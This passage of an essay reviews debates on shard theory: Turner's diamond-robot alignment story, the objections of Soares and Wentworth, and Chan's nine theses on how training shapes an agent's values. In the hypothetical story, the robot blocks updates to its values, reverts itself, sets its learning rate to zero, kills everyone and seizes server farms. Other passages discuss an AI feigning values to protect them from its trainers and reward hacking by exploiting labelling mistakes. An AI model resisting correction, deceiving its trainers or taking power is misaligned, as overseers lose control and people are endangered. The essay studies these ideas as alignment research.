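However, Pope and Turner didn't explain how attention selects the thoughts that compete, or how a goal that someone has only heard about becomes strong enough to override a rewarded habit. This is a fair objection to the theory they actually proposed. Someone who had spent 23 years in computational cognitive neuroscience went further in a reply to the appraisal, arguing that people choose explicit goals through a process distinct from habit learning. If that is right, claim 5 needs an account of deliberate choice as well as bargaining among shards.

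ErisApprentice also objected to Chan's wording. Chan had summarised the theory as saying that values depend heavily on the order of experiences and relatively little on the architecture of the brain or network. ErisApprentice replied that a dog given a human's experiences would still have quite different values. The commenter Martin answered that the original theory predicts this too, because a dog's brain finds different things rewarding and can learn different things, and both affect its reinforcement events. Architecture matters little only when rewards and abilities are held constant. Chan's example was two types of neural network trained on the same data in the same order, and Martin concluded that the summary could mislead readers who applied it to animals. ErisApprentice still thought that brain structure mattered somewhat more than Pope and Turner allowed, but described the disagreement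 as one of scale.

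## Nate Soares's reading: train around diamonds and hope

While Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory as an account of people, Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticised how Turner hoped to use it in AI. On 13 October 2022 he responded to Turner's most detailed training proposal, in which a robot learns to care about diamonds. Soares thought the proposal was basically to "train it around diamonds, do some reward-shaping, and hope" that at least some concern for diamonds "makes it across the gap". Reward-shaping means giving reward for partial progress, such as a step towards a diamond. The gap is presumably between a simple robot and an AI smart enough to reflect on its own values.

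### How the robot comes to want diamonds

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) simplifies the alignment problem by replacing human values, which are complicated, with diamonds. The goal was an AI that would make a lot of diamonds, and for this exercise it didn't matter if the AI killed everyone. Turner wrote the story because someone had told him he was more specific when criticising outer and inner alignment than when considering alternatives. He warned that many of the story's details would turn out to be wrong. He also thought language models were a more likely route to general AI than the reinforcement learning he described.

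The network first learns to predict large amounts of several kinds of data, which gives it a world model and, Turner hoped, a concept of diamonds much like a person's. It then learns to control a robot body by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. So before the robot receives any reward, it has a concept of diamonds and knows how to approach one.

The trainers then reward the robot for approaching diamonds. Because it already has the concept of a diamond, a small change to the weights could produce the rule "if there is a diamond, move towards it". But the same reward could also strengthen a rule about gems or shiny things. To prevent this, the trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the robot for approaching the replacement. They do this early, while the robot knows nothing about its training and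 so can't feign an interest in diamonds to protect some other value. Turner suggested that they could also look inside the network to choose decoys, so that only the diamond concept separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones.

The tasks gradually get harder. The robot first walks to a diamond, then later wins simulated chess games and solves real mazes. Each task ends near a diamond, with a reward. The robot also acquires other shards, including one for seeking power, but Turner expected the diamond shard to grow most because a diamond is present at every reward. The trainers also offer gambles. The robot gets a penalty for taking two guaranteed diamonds and a reward for taking a 50 percent chance of five. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so the robot learns to prefer having more diamonds.

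In time the robot learns to predict its own behaviour. Turner compared it to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If he doesn't know this, he will wrongly predict that he can walk past the bag without eating any. Once the robot also understands its training, it can foresee that some updates would make it care less about diamonds, and it avoids them for the same reason that the trash robot left its reward button alone. The diamond robot might test an update on a copy of itself, restore an earlier version if its values had drifted, or temporarily set its own learning rate to zero. Meanwhile it kills everyone and takes over the world's server farms, which removes any competitors.

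The last stage is the values handshake. By now the robot has shards for acquiring, seeing, producing and being near diamonds, as well as shards for power, reward and games, and a weak one for human approval. These sometimes conflict. For example, the robot might stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss its only chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it acquired the 100 first, it could still look at the nearby one afterwards. The shards agree to remove such conflicts until the robot has one stable set of goals, dominated by the shards that pursue diamonds most aggressively.

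### Many diamonds, not as many as possible

Soares pointed out that Turner's story doesn't solve the diamond maximisation problem that MIRI originally posed. That problem is to design an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, and researchers may assume unrealistic amounts of computing power. An AI that makes a decent amount of diamond while spending much of its resources on other things would not meet that standard. MIRI's researchers thought that solving the problem would teach them how to direct a mind at a target in general.

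Soares's criticism was right, but Turner hadn't claimed that his approach would produce a diamond maximiser. Early in the essay he wrote that the AI needn't maximise diamonds, and in a footnote he called pure diamond maximisers "anti-natural". He told Soares that MIRI should not have chosen the diamond-maximiser problem. On 16 December, two months after the criticism, he added a more prominent note that the story "is not trying to get a diamond maximizer".

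Turner's wording made the confusion easy. His title resembled the name of MIRI's problem, and he wrote that he thought simple techniques could "just solve diamond-alignment". He also said the gambles would make the agent "more like a diamond-maximizer", and he ended the story with an AI whose shards had crystallised into a single utility function. Someone who missed the footnote could reasonably have thought he was trying to solve MIRI's problem.

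### What the restatement leaves out

Soares's sentence mentions only some of Turner's stages, and it is easy to repeat. He didn't present it as a full summary. He called the proposal "admirably-concrete" and said he was only gesturing briefly at his own beliefs.

| Stage of Turner's story | In Soares's sentence | Elsewhere in his criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining supplies a concept of diamonds | No | No |
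| Decoys discourage rules about other objects | Perhaps, as "reward-shaping" | No |
| Harder tasks all end near a diamond | "Train it around diamonds" | Yes, as a source of unrelated goals |
| A diamond shard forms | Yes, as something to hope for | Yes, as doubtful |
| The AI prevents value drift | No | No |
| The shards reach a values handshake | No | Only as the problem of resolving inner conflicts |

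Soares's summary replaces Turner's last two stages with the word "hope." In those stages, Turner proposed a mechanism, which might be wrong, for why an AI that cared about diamonds would go on caring about them.

### Would the robot learn to think?

Soares doubted that training a robot only around diamonds would produce a general intelligence, because he thought the robot would never really learn to think. If the trainers gave it tasks that required thought, the rewards for those tasks would also strengthen goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

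Turner replied that his curriculum already required thought, since it included chess and mazes, and that trainers could put a diamond at the end of any difficult task with a clear endpoint. He also cited research on expert judgment as an analogy. Simple formulas often predict better than experts do, and one common explanation, as he recalled, is that experts are good at noticing which factors matter but bad at weighing them. Similarly, a robot might learn its skills by imitating people and then surpass them, because reinforcement learning would find better ways to combine those skills.

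He conceded that this would take a lot of data. In the comments on the diamond post, which Turner published as TurnTrout, someone worried that less careful developers who trained their AI in simulation would overtake his robot. Turner agreed that another method could probably reach superintelligence faster on a similar budget, but said he hadn't been trying to find the most competitive one.

Turner also accepted that the AI would acquire goals unrelated to diamonds, and thought it would be fine for the AI to value understanding the world. But whether these extra goals are harmless depends on what happens to the diamond shard when the AI reflects. Turner's curriculum therefore addresses the worry that the AI would stay unintelligent, but not the worry about unrelated goals.

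### Diamonds or glittering things

Soares also expected any diamond-like goal to come with many others, unless the trainers were very careful. The robot might care about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or its own proximity to diamonds rather than their existence. Turner called this one of his main worries but thought fairly simple measures could plausibly deal with it. He asked why the robot should care about proximity "rather than" the presence of diamonds, when it could care about both.

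The decoys do answer the example of glittering things, because the trainers would penalise the robot for approaching those. But they don't address proximity, since the robot is near a diamond whenever it completes a task and receives its reward. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised the same problem in a comment on the diamond post. He noted that arguably none of the proposed training rewards the robot for causing more diamonds to exist. The robot might not even consider making them, and could come to dislike diamonds that were far away. He suggested rewarding it for creating diamonds instead.

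Turner agreed that the trainers could add such a reward, but he expected the robot to make diamonds anyway. He said he would find it cool to build Dyson swarms, huge arrays of solar collectors around a star, although nobody had ever rewarded him for building one. The example shows that people's goals can go beyond anything that brought them reward, but not that a robot's interest in being near diamonds would become an interest in producing them.

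### What survives reflection

Soares's remaining objection was about what happens when the AI starts to examine its own values. He thought the result would depend heavily on how it resolved its inner conflicts. He gave the example that many people could not kill a hundred thousand people one after another but could still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, someone like this might decide to care more about people out of sight, or less about those nearby. He also described a person who really enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger than the unease, but it might not survive reflection. Soares saw no argument that an AI with diamond shards and many other shards would settle on valuing diamonds.

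Soares wrote that the section on reflection in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* says almost nothing about this, and describes little more than the AI becoming able to tell that it has shards. Turner replied that the argument was in the next two sections, on value drift and the values handshake. The argument is that an AI that mostly chooses plans by how many diamonds they lead to won't choose to adopt goals that lead to fewer.

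For the same reason, he rejected Soares's prediction that the AI would probably fill the universe with something other than diamond. A strong diamond shard would bid against that plan.

Turner also responded to the example of the rival group. As with the fear of spiders, he thought that to survive, a shard must be active across many situations, including when the agent reflects. The enjoyment of mockery might disappear because it directly opposes other powerful values, such as kindness. A diamond shard and a power shard would mostly compete for resources, such as energy, so they could trade. He imagined an AI that also wanted staples and used one kind of comet to make staples and another to make diamonds.

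These replies restore the missing mechanism, but they assume that diamonds already dominate the AI's decisions when it begins to reflect, which Soares doubted. A shard could determine every decision in a maze and still have little influence on the AI's thoughts about its own goals. One commenter on Soares's criticism argued that the shards most closely tied to reflection would prevail, and that these would more likely be shards for seeking power or doing science, since they would help to build the planning system that does the reflecting. Another suggested that the trainers could treat reflection as one more situation and reward the AI when it concluded that it wanted more diamonds, but didn't know how far training in mazes would activate the diamond shard during reflection.

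Turner made several concessions that support Soares. He told Soares that reflection did seem sensitive in some ways, and that the question needed much more work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. Under the diamond post, Turner noted that even a smart agent that understood value drift might give in to temptation. He had sometimes opened a web page after telling himself that it would change his values in a way he didn't endorse.

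Commenters on the diamond post also questioned the earlier stages. Turner had suggested that reward would keep the original diamond concept in use as the AI learned more advanced ones. He agreed with a commenter who said it could easily turn out otherwise. Another said the story depends heavily on path dependence, because the first shard to succeed has to keep growing without its goal changing. This commenter said path dependence might almost vanish in very large networks, where each update makes only a small change, and thought it too good to be true that gradient descent would have just the property alignment needs. Turner replied that this wasn't a reason for it to fail.

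The commenter who had doubted that the diamond concept would stay in use also observed that the theory explains little about how an agent gets from its initial reflexes to the handshake, in which shards negotiate like rational agents. Turner pointed to the September post's account of the baby's first crude planning, which partly fills this gap, but he agreed that the gap was still substantial. Soares's question about which values survive reflection therefore remains open even when the omitted stages are restored.

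### "We don't need one"

Turner thought Soares's sentence implied that Turner had offered nothing new or impressive. He replied that he wasn't proposing "an awesome new alignment technique" but rather "that we don't need one". Out of context, this could mean that alignment will happen on its own, or that researchers already know how to do it.

Neither reading fits the essay, which Turner ended with five open questions, starting with whether shard theory is broadly right. He asked how trainers could make sure that the diamond concept and the diamond shard both form, and how the shard could avoid being removed by other shards. He also asked what would happen if an AI that believed it was a robot discovered that it was running on a server farm, since its wish to be "near" diamonds might no longer activate properly. He expected stories about human values to be harder to tell than stories about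 diamonds, but not fundamentally harder.

A more accurate reading is that ordinary reward might be enough if trainers understood well how a reinforcement schedule shapes values, so they might not need to invent a different kind of training. In the discussion under the diamond post, Turner said that if his story worked at all, one of the "dumbest" ideas in alignment, rewarding the agent when something good happens, could succeed even with superhuman AI. Researchers could learn more about this idea from existing systems.

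Turner gave Soares two reasons to count this as progress. Once trainers have solved a problem in his plan, such as getting the right diamond concept to form, it stays solved, whereas there is always another way to exploit a reward function. He also compared his proposal to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which was good advice even though nobody could predict how the trained networks would work inside. The comparison helps explain the remark, but it also shows how much Turner's plan depends on that missing knowledge. Vision researchers can test a network on new pictures and retrain it if it fails, while the AI in the diamond story eventually takes control of its own training.

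### Fake diamonds and imperfect labels

Wentworth told Turner that most pieces of the story were basically right, but that it had at least one fatal flaw. It assumed the trainers would always reward the right behaviour. He expected people to make mistakes when labelling situations as good or bad. An AI that learned to predict the labels, mistakes included, would get reward in some cases where an AI that looked only for diamonds would not. Training would therefore strengthen a shard that followed the labelling process more than it would strengthen the diamond shard.

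This was a close reading of what Turner had written. At the time, the post said that rules about diamonds "perfectly classify" the situations that call for approach. Turner admitted that he probably shouldn't have written "perfectly", and the post now says "strongly distinguish" instead. Even before he saw Wentworth's comment, he had added that a few mistaken rewards would do little harm. He expected the diamond shard's strength to decline smoothly as mistakes became more common, except perhaps when the shard was already very weak.

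Pope doubted that the AI would learn the labelling process. People don't usually come to pursue the activity of their own reward circuits, and they have to study neuroscience to find out that these circuits exist. He thought a network would more easily memorise a few exceptions than discover the distant cause of its rewards. Wentworth partly accepted this but answered that the AI could exploit any simple pattern in the labelling mistakes without understanding the whole process. His example was a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

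Turner objected to the standard for calling a reward mistaken. It requires a correct reward for comparison, and he didn't know what the perfect reinforcement schedule for diamonds would be. He would judge a schedule by whether it produced an AI that cared about diamonds, and the perfect one might include some strange rewards. He therefore asked Wentworth to explain how each mistake would change the AI's thinking. For example, if a trainer rewarded the robot 99 percent of the time for cut gems and 90 percent of the time for uncut ones, Turner expected only a somewhat stronger preference for cut gems. A 2025 experiment tested what a model learns when all its labels are correct.

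Wentworth replied that this kind of mistake was safe because the trainer had only withheld some deserved rewards. He said the danger was in rewarding the robot for approaching a convincing fake.

Suppose the robot meets 1,000 stones that look like diamonds, of which 900 are real and 100 are fake. The labeller recognises 60 of the fakes and penalises the robot for approaching them, but takes the other 40 for diamonds and rewards it. If the robot can tell real stones from fake ones and can predict which fakes will fool the labeller, it could learn any of these rules:

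| Rule | Labels it matches |
|---|---|
| Approach real diamonds | 960 |
| Approach anything that looks like a diamond | 940 |
| Approach whatever the labeller takes for a diamond | 1,000 |

The labeller's penalties do some good, because they make the crude rule about appearances fit worse than the rule about real diamonds. If the labeller had missed more than half of the fakes, the crude rule would have fitted better than the rule about real diamonds. But the rule about the labeller's beliefs fits best whenever the labeller makes any mistakes.

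How much this matters depends on how much training strengthens a shard for matching the rewards better. Wentworth expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with how well it matched the rewards. If each mismatch halved a shard's weight relative to its rivals, the labeller shard would end up 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as strong as the diamond shard. Turner expected the effect to be closer to proportional. If every rewarded approach strengthened the matching shards by one unit, the labeller shard would have 940 units and the diamond shard 900, a difference of about 4 percent.

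Even that small difference could matter. Turner guessed that, in a values handshake, shards would get shares roughly proportional to their strength. If the robot had no other shards, the diamond shard would control about 49 percent of its resources, and the robot would make a lot of real diamonds. But suppose that bids add up, as they do in Leon Lang's version of the theory, and that they grow with the number of stones. Both shards bid for a real diamond, so a plan to make one gets 1,840 units of support. A plan to make two convincing fakes gets 1,880 from the labeller shard alone. If the robot could make two fakes with the resources needed for one diamond, it would make the fakes.

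Wentworth later said that his argument didn't depend on exponential growth, because under many conditions rewarding a stand-in for diamonds would produce an agent that cared about the stand-in. He also complained that Turner had dismissed older arguments about reward because of how they were worded. He thought the claim that an agent will optimise for whatever brings it reward would lose little of its force if restated as a claim about which shards grow fastest.

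Turner eventually suggested that they had partly been discussing different requirements. He agreed that trainers might need a lot of skill to give good rewards in the situations the AI actually meets. But he denied that they need a reward function that stays correct in every situation the AI could imagine, and he was relieved that his story didn't require one. The AI does meet the 40 mislabelled fakes, so Wentworth's objection applies to the story even as Turner understood it.

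## Lawrence Chan's nine theses

Lawrence Chan, who posts on LessWrong as LawrenceC, published a summary of shard theory on 19 December 2022 that divided it into nine numbered theses. Some later discussions start from his list instead of the September post. Nate Soares had little faith in Turner's diamond story, but he liked Chan's summary of the theory behind it enough to offer him $3,000.

### A summary from outside

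Chan did not belong to Team Shard. A conversation with Thomas Kwa, who had criticised an alignment plan based on shard theory, inspired the summary. Chan discussed the theory several times with Turner and received substantial feedback from Charles Foster, one of the four people behind the LessWrong series. He still warned readers that he was "probably misrepresenting Team Shard's beliefs in a few places".

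Chan was writing for people who already knew machine learning and might find the existing introductions long-winded. He wanted to state the theory's claims rather than justify them, and he asked readers not to blame Team Shard for arguments he had left out. Each thesis has a one-line heading and an explanation. Near the end of the post, he gave his own opinion of all nine.

Along with the prize, Soares suggested adding the one-line theses at the top, a tweet-length version of the whole theory, and a list of "security assumptions", the conditions on which a plan depends, such as the AI being unable to tell training from deployment. Chan thought at first that the table of contents already served as a short version, but when Soares said he would still like one, Chan put all nine theses at the top. He didn't add a list of assumptions. With the theses at the top, readers could easily copy them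 without the explanations, where Chan had put most of his qualifications.

| Thesis | Chan's heading, in short | Nearest part of the 2022 theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents consist of shards, which influence decisions in some contexts | Claim 2 |
| 2 | Shards mostly care about concepts in the world model, not sensations or reward | Claim 4 |
| 3 | Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped | The juice story |
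| 4 | The reward function is a poor guide to what an agent pursues | Claim 1 |
| 5 | Agentic shards will seize power | Claim 5, with a takeover instead of an agreement |
| 6 | Values depend heavily on the path of training and little on architecture | Claim 3 for the path, none for architecture |
| 7 | Trainers can reliably shape final values through the reward schedule | Claims 3 and 6 |
| 8 | "Goal misgeneralization" is not a problem for alignment | Claim 6 |
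| 9 | Shard theory is a good model of how people form values | The theory of human values as a whole |

Theses 2 and 4 restore the two points that the shorter summaries tended to drop. Chan also explained that shards are not full subagents, because many are inactive most of the time and by default they carry out learned strategies without planning. A juice shard might learn to bring a memory of juice to mind at a useful moment because that led to more juice in the past, but if it has never drawn attention to a juice pouch, there is no reason to expect it to start.

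Chan's contrasts between shard theory and rival theories were less reliable. Byrnes corrected one contrast. A writer who had described the mind as a collection of subagents pointed out that those subagents could also lie dormant, and that some only followed learned habits. Chan agreed that he should have read that writer's work first.

Chan acknowledged that the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one, and that it didn't specify what form bids take or how they combine into an action. Partly for these reasons, he wasn't convinced that shards were the right unit of analysis. In the comments he explained that he could easily divide his own motives into learned fragments of behaviour, but that the same is true of almost any agent, including one that rationally maximises a single goal. The idea that each fragment cares about something of its own, such as juice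 or candy, didn't match his experience. This is a fair objection to thesis 1 and doesn't distort the theory.

Turner replied at length under the post to dispute Chan's own view that training selects for agents that pursue reward. Neither he nor any other proponent objected there to the wording of any thesis. The argument that theses 5 to 8 changed the theory therefore relies on comparing the texts.

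### Takeover or agreement

Chan's thesis "Agentic shards will seize power" is about control within a single agent, though it could easily be mistaken for a prediction that AI will take over the world. By an agentic shard he meant one that has a specific goal and pursues it strategically in every context, whereas other shards may be little more than reflexes. For example, a "be healthy" shard steers him away from a candy store, so the candy shard never becomes active, and a "do work" shard steers him away from video games.

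A shard gets no reinforcement from situations that the agent avoids. While the health shard keeps growing, the candy shard stays the same, so its share of influence shrinks. Chan added that regularization, a pressure in training towards simpler networks, may speed this up by removing circuits that do little.

A footnote gives a toy version. Each shard produces one number, called a logit, and the agent follows the advice of shard *i* with probability

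P(i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

where ℓᵢ is that shard's logit. Suppose that the health shard and the candy shard both start with a logit of 1, so that each gets its way half the time. If reinforcement raises the health shard's logit to 4 and the candy shard's stays at 1, the candy shard's share falls from 50 percent to e / (e + e⁴), or about 5 percent. If the health shard reached 10, the candy shard would have about 0.01 percent. The candy shard is no weaker than before. It has lost its influence only because its rival grew.

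The example depends on the candy shard never receiving reinforcement again. If people kept bringing candy to the office and the candy shard's logit also rose to 4, it would be back at 50 percent. Chan's definition makes this less likely, because an agentic shard acts strategically in all contexts and would presumably keep its owner away from the office candy too. But the outcome then depends largely on that definition. Under claim 2, a shard influences decisions in some situations and not in others, so a shard that is always active is a special case, and the theory has to explain how it develops.

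The formula also makes the agent follow one shard at a time, so it cannot compromise between them. In Leon Lang's version, active shards add their scores, so a weak shard can decide between options that a strong one scores equally. If the health shard scored an apple and a pear equally and a weak pear shard added 1 to the pear, the agent would be about 2.7 times as likely to choose the pear, however strong the health shard was. Turner's idea that shards can reach agreement while giving up little depends on many such choices existing.

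The 2022 texts described a values handshake as the likely result of growing coherence. Chan didn't mention one in his statement of the theory. He came closest in his own opinion of thesis 5, where he was unsure whether agents become coherent through a power grab or through "shards merging and reconciling". He presented the second possibility as an alternative to the theory, but Pope and Turner had already proposed it.

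The idea of a takeover predates Chan. Turner had described a person whose fear of spiders loses out when they reflect, and his diamond story ends with the most aggressive diamond shards in the lead. Udell had written about large shards bypassing smaller ones. Chan kept this half of claim 5 and left out the half about agreement.

The omission affects claim 6. Turner and Udell both hoped that an AI's concern for people, even if it was only one value among many, could bargain for a share of the future. If agentic shards simply take over, that concern gets no share unless it belongs to one of them. A reader who knows only thesis 5 would therefore miss one of the proponents' main reasons for hope. Byrnes had made much the same prediction as thesis 5 when he told Udell that an AI might crush its human values, but he offered it as an objection.

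### One early choice

Path dependence, the first half of thesis 6, is part of the original theory. Chan illustrated it with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will bring. His agent is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest estimate, and pessimistic, meaning its first estimates are too low. It therefore settles on the first action that brings any reward.

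Suppose one route through a maze gives a reward of 1 and another gives 10. The agent starts with an estimate of 0 for both, takes the route with the higher estimate, and picks at random when the estimates are equal. After each trip it moves its estimate for that route halfway towards the reward it received. If it tries the poor route first, that estimate rises to 0.5 while the estimate for the good route stays at 0. The agent therefore keeps taking the poor route, whose estimate approaches 1, and never tries the good one. If it had tried the good route first, it would have kept taking that one instead, so a single random choice can give two identical agents in identical mazes opposite habits.

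But the habit comes from poor exploration. If the agent began by expecting 20 from each route, every trip would yield less than it expected, so it would try both. By the eighth trip it would have settled on the route worth 10, whichever it tried first. Chan noted that agents that fail to explore have this problem in general. Even AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, might sit in a corner for ever if it began with a strong enough belief that doing anything else would bring terrible punishment. He expected existing methods, such as pretraining and imitating people, to prevent many such failures in practice.

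The maze example also shows only that behaviour can depend on an early accident, not that values can, since an agent may take a route without caring about it. Chan's other example is somewhat more relevant. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT several times, changing only the random seed and the order of the examples, and the models generalised differently to new cases.

Chan wrote that shard theorists expect a large degree of path dependence from almost all current reinforcement learning methods. He agreed that there would be some, but he expected training on many tasks to remove odd values that didn't earn high reward, unless the agent hid them from its trainers. He therefore thought it more productive to study how to prevent that kind of deception.

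The second half of thesis 6, about architecture, has less support. Chan explained that shard theorists "sometimes" claim that values depend little on architecture, the arrangement of a network's parts, but he left "sometimes" out of the heading. In his example, a transformer and a convolutional network, two common designs, see the same data in the same order and end up with broadly similar values. The claim is not among the six in the 2022 texts, and Turner had acknowledged that the choice of learning algorithm, a related choice, would substantially affect values. Chan thus turned an occasional claim into half of a main thesis, which ErisApprentice later criticised.

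Chan called the claim very controversial. He had studied small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. These networks solved the task by representing numbers as waves of certain key frequencies. A one-layer transformer used three to five frequencies, while a simpler two-layer network with about as many parameters used up to 50. Architecture therefore greatly affected how the networks worked, at least on this task.

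### Predicting values and choosing them

In his heading for thesis 7, "We can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the reward schedule", Chan presented a hope with no date attached as an ability that people already had. His explanation describes research that nobody had done. Researchers would have to find a reliable map from descriptions of training to final values, then invert it to work out which training would produce the values they wanted. Chan added in parentheses that they might not manage this before "truly transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a vast scale, in which case the method would come too late for the first such systems.

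The earlier texts support only the hope, because Udell left the prediction of values to future research and Turner called it the bottleneck. Chan's explanation also gives Turner's diamond story too much credit by describing it as a sketch of training that would produce an AI that reliably cares about diamonds. Turner had ended the story by asking how trainers could make sure that a diamond shard would form at all.

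Chan did see that thesis 7 doesn't follow from thesis 6. Values might depend on the path of training chaotically, so that a tiny change in the schedule has a large effect. They might also depend on the network's random starting weights, or shift unpredictably when the AI's capabilities grow quickly. If T stands for everything the trainers deliberately choose, including the reinforcement schedule, and s for the random seed that sets the starting weights, then the final values are

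V = f(T, s)

To invert f, trainers need a training setup T that produces acceptable values V for almost every seed s, or a way to identify the seeds that don't. If they can predict V only on average, they still won't know the values of the one network they deploy.

Chan's evidence that seeds matter came from four one-layer transformers trained on modular addition with the same settings and data but different seeds. Three used four key frequencies and the other used three, and the frequencies differed between networks. An earlier network by the researcher Neel Nanda had used five. Every update used the whole data set at once, so the order of experiences can't explain the differences, and trainers couldn't have removed them by rearranging the schedule.

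This is a good reason to doubt the word "reliably". However, the frequency a network uses is part of its method for adding numbers, not a goal, and networks with different methods can reach the same total without having different goals. The networks show that the same training can produce different mechanisms, but not how often different mechanisms lead to different values.

Chan accepted that some training schedule could in principle shape an agent's values reliably, but he expected this to be quite difficult in practice. He thought it was mainly an empirical question and wanted more concrete proposals and experiments. He noted that most other approaches to alignment either rest on the assumption that designing such training requires further tools, such as a deep understanding of a network's inner workings, or are meant to do it only for limited kinds of AI. Still, he didn't think the idea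 was far-fetched, since the alignment researcher Jan Leike had also argued that people could build an AI with the right values, though by a different method.

### Misgeneralising from what?

Chan headed thesis 8 with the claim that "goal misgeneralization" is not a problem for AI alignment. Beneath the heading, he made the weaker claim that inner misalignment "need not necessarily be bad news for alignment", because inner and outer misalignment might cancel out. If the reward function is slightly wrong, an agent that departs from it in the right direction may be better than one that follows it exactly. But trainers could count on this only if they understood very well how values form. Later in the post, when Chan gave his opinion of the thesis, he labeled it "necessity of studying goal misgeneralization", which doesn't imply that the problem is harmless.

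Wentworth's example of fake diamonds shows how departing from the reward function could help. If a robot comes to care about real diamonds even though its trainers sometimes rewarded it for approaching fakes, the trainers would be pleased. Chan called this kind of departure "goal misgeneralization". The term can also mean pursuing a goal that the trainers didn't intend, and in that sense the robot has generalised well. Readers of thesis 8 who have the second meaning in mind will think shard theorists are untroubled by AI that wants the wrong things.

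Chan cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that gives cause for concern. They trained an agent in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and it kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. The researchers had rewarded it for reaching the coin, which was what they wanted, so the reward contained no mistake for the agent's mistake to cancel.

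A commenter on Chan's post suggested using the same game to test shard theory. Researchers could find the circuit that makes the agent run right and examine saved versions of the network to see when the circuit formed. They could then retrain the agent to go for the coin and watch how the new behaviour developed. This test would address thesis 7 directly, because it traces how a known training history changes the network's behaviour.

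In explaining thesis 8, Chan keeps the condition that trainers must understand value formation, but leaves it out of the heading. ErisApprentice later repeated the heading's stronger claim in an appraisal.

Chan himself raised a fair objection to thesis 8. He agreed that the line between outer and inner alignment isn't clean and that more people should think of reward as a chisel, but he found the distinction useful. It lets some researchers work on supervision that is good on average, for instance by having AIs debate in front of a human judge, while others study why a trained agent might ignore its objective. He also thought that a perfect reward function might be unnecessary if the overseer was smarter than the agent and became smarter as the agent did.

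### From thesis to assumption

*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later discussion on LessWrong, opens with Chan's nine headings without his explanations. Chain of thought is the reasoning that some language models write out before they answer. The opening post suggests that it gives people an imperfect but much better view of how models reason, so it is time to reevaluate shard theory. The discussion dates from after January 2023, since one reply recommends Lang's ten claims.

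One participant had argued that the shard model wouldn't hold for long, because a more agentic shard or group of shards would eventually seize control. They then noticed that Chan had listed "agentic shards will seize power", which they took to be an assumption of the theory, and wondered whether their argument was a criticism of the theory at all. They asked whether shard theory is "just meant to be an intermediate theory" or still holds after the takeover.

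Chan had called the statement a thesis and argued for it. Proponents can fairly ask a critic to grant an assumption for the sake of argument, but they have to defend a prediction. By treating the takeover as an assumption, the participant nearly dropped a reasonable objection. The participant also credited the theory's proponents with predicting a takeover, although the 2022 texts had presented agreement as a possibility too.

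Those texts do answer the participant's question. Pope and Turner meant the theory to cover the later stage too, because the shards that take part in a handshake supply the agent's final goals. When a commenter on Chan's post asked why shards would survive once a more agentic part had won, someone made a similar point, replying that the systems an agent uses to plan and evaluate are themselves made of shards. Still, if a single shard ended up with nearly all the influence, the theory would explain where the agent's goal came from but would add little to an ordinary account of an agent with one goal.

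Another participant in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thought the theory described current language models fairly well but was "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to future ones. They thought that a more intelligent and reflective AI would probably become more coherent, until it was in effect maximising whichever of its competing goals had prevailed, and that it might also form an accurate concept of reward and start to pursue reward. The first prediction fits the 2022 theory better than the participant suggested, because the AI in Turner's diamond story ends up with a single utility function. The second conflicts with claim 1, under which reward-seekers are possible but not the default.

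The same participant described Chan's post as fairly sceptical of shard theory, but the nine headings at the top of the discussion don't show that scepticism. None of the replies tested either prediction against an actual chain of thought.

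## The dispute over whether training selects for reward seekers

Chan had predicted that advanced AIs would behave as if they were pursuing reward. He agreed with Turner that reward is not always an agent's goal, but he saw good reason to expect something like reward hacking (earning reward in ways the trainers didn't intend). His reason was a version of the selection argument, and it started a long exchange under his post.

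### Why wider training might favour reward

Chan's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reinforcement learning selects for AIs that earn more reward on the training tasks.
2. As the tasks become more varied, fewer features of the world coincide perfectly with reward.
3. An agent that pursues something that only usually coincides with reward earns less than an agent that directly pursues its own representation of reward.
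4. So wide enough training will favour agents that pursue reward.

Premise 2 is Chan's answer to examples like Turner's red goal, in which reward, the goal and the colour red always occur together. The CoinRun agent that learned to run right would lose reward as soon as its trainers put coins elsewhere. Chan took this intuition partly from research on making models robust, where rebalancing the training data and retraining is generally enough to remove many accidental correlations.

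Moving the coin would not distinguish an agent that wants coins from one that wants the reward for reaching them, because both would go to the coin in every level. To distinguish them, the trainers would need levels in which reaching the coin and getting the reward are separate, as diamonds and rewards are in Wentworth's example of mislabelled fakes. Premise 2 therefore works well for ruling out agents that pursue accidental features such as direction, but much less well for ruling out agents that pursue the thing the trainers meant to reward.

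Chan borrowed a comparison from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who likened treating reward as the agent's target to Newtonian mechanics and treating it as a chisel to general relativity. In this comparison, the target view breaks down in important cases but is a decent first approximation. In the comments, Chan wrote that if trainers select hard enough for agents that do well on X, they should end up with agents that care about "things like X". For example, agents selected for human approval would seek approval even where people would object if they knew all the facts. He didn't claim that the agents would care about exactly X, and he thought his claim was fairly uncontroversial.

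### Rifles for wolves

Turner disagreed. He first argued that many goals fit the same feedback. If the trainers press a reward button when an AI tells jokes, they select for human approval, but also for every other goal that would have led to the same button presses. One such goal might match human approval until next year and then differ wildly in an unfamiliar situation involving cheese-making. Turner suspected that people single out approval only because it comes to mind easily.

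An obvious answer is that a network is less likely to learn the cheese-making goal because it is more complicated. Turner found that reasonable but pointed out that it is a claim about how networks learn, which is the kind of claim some people hope to avoid by using selection arguments.

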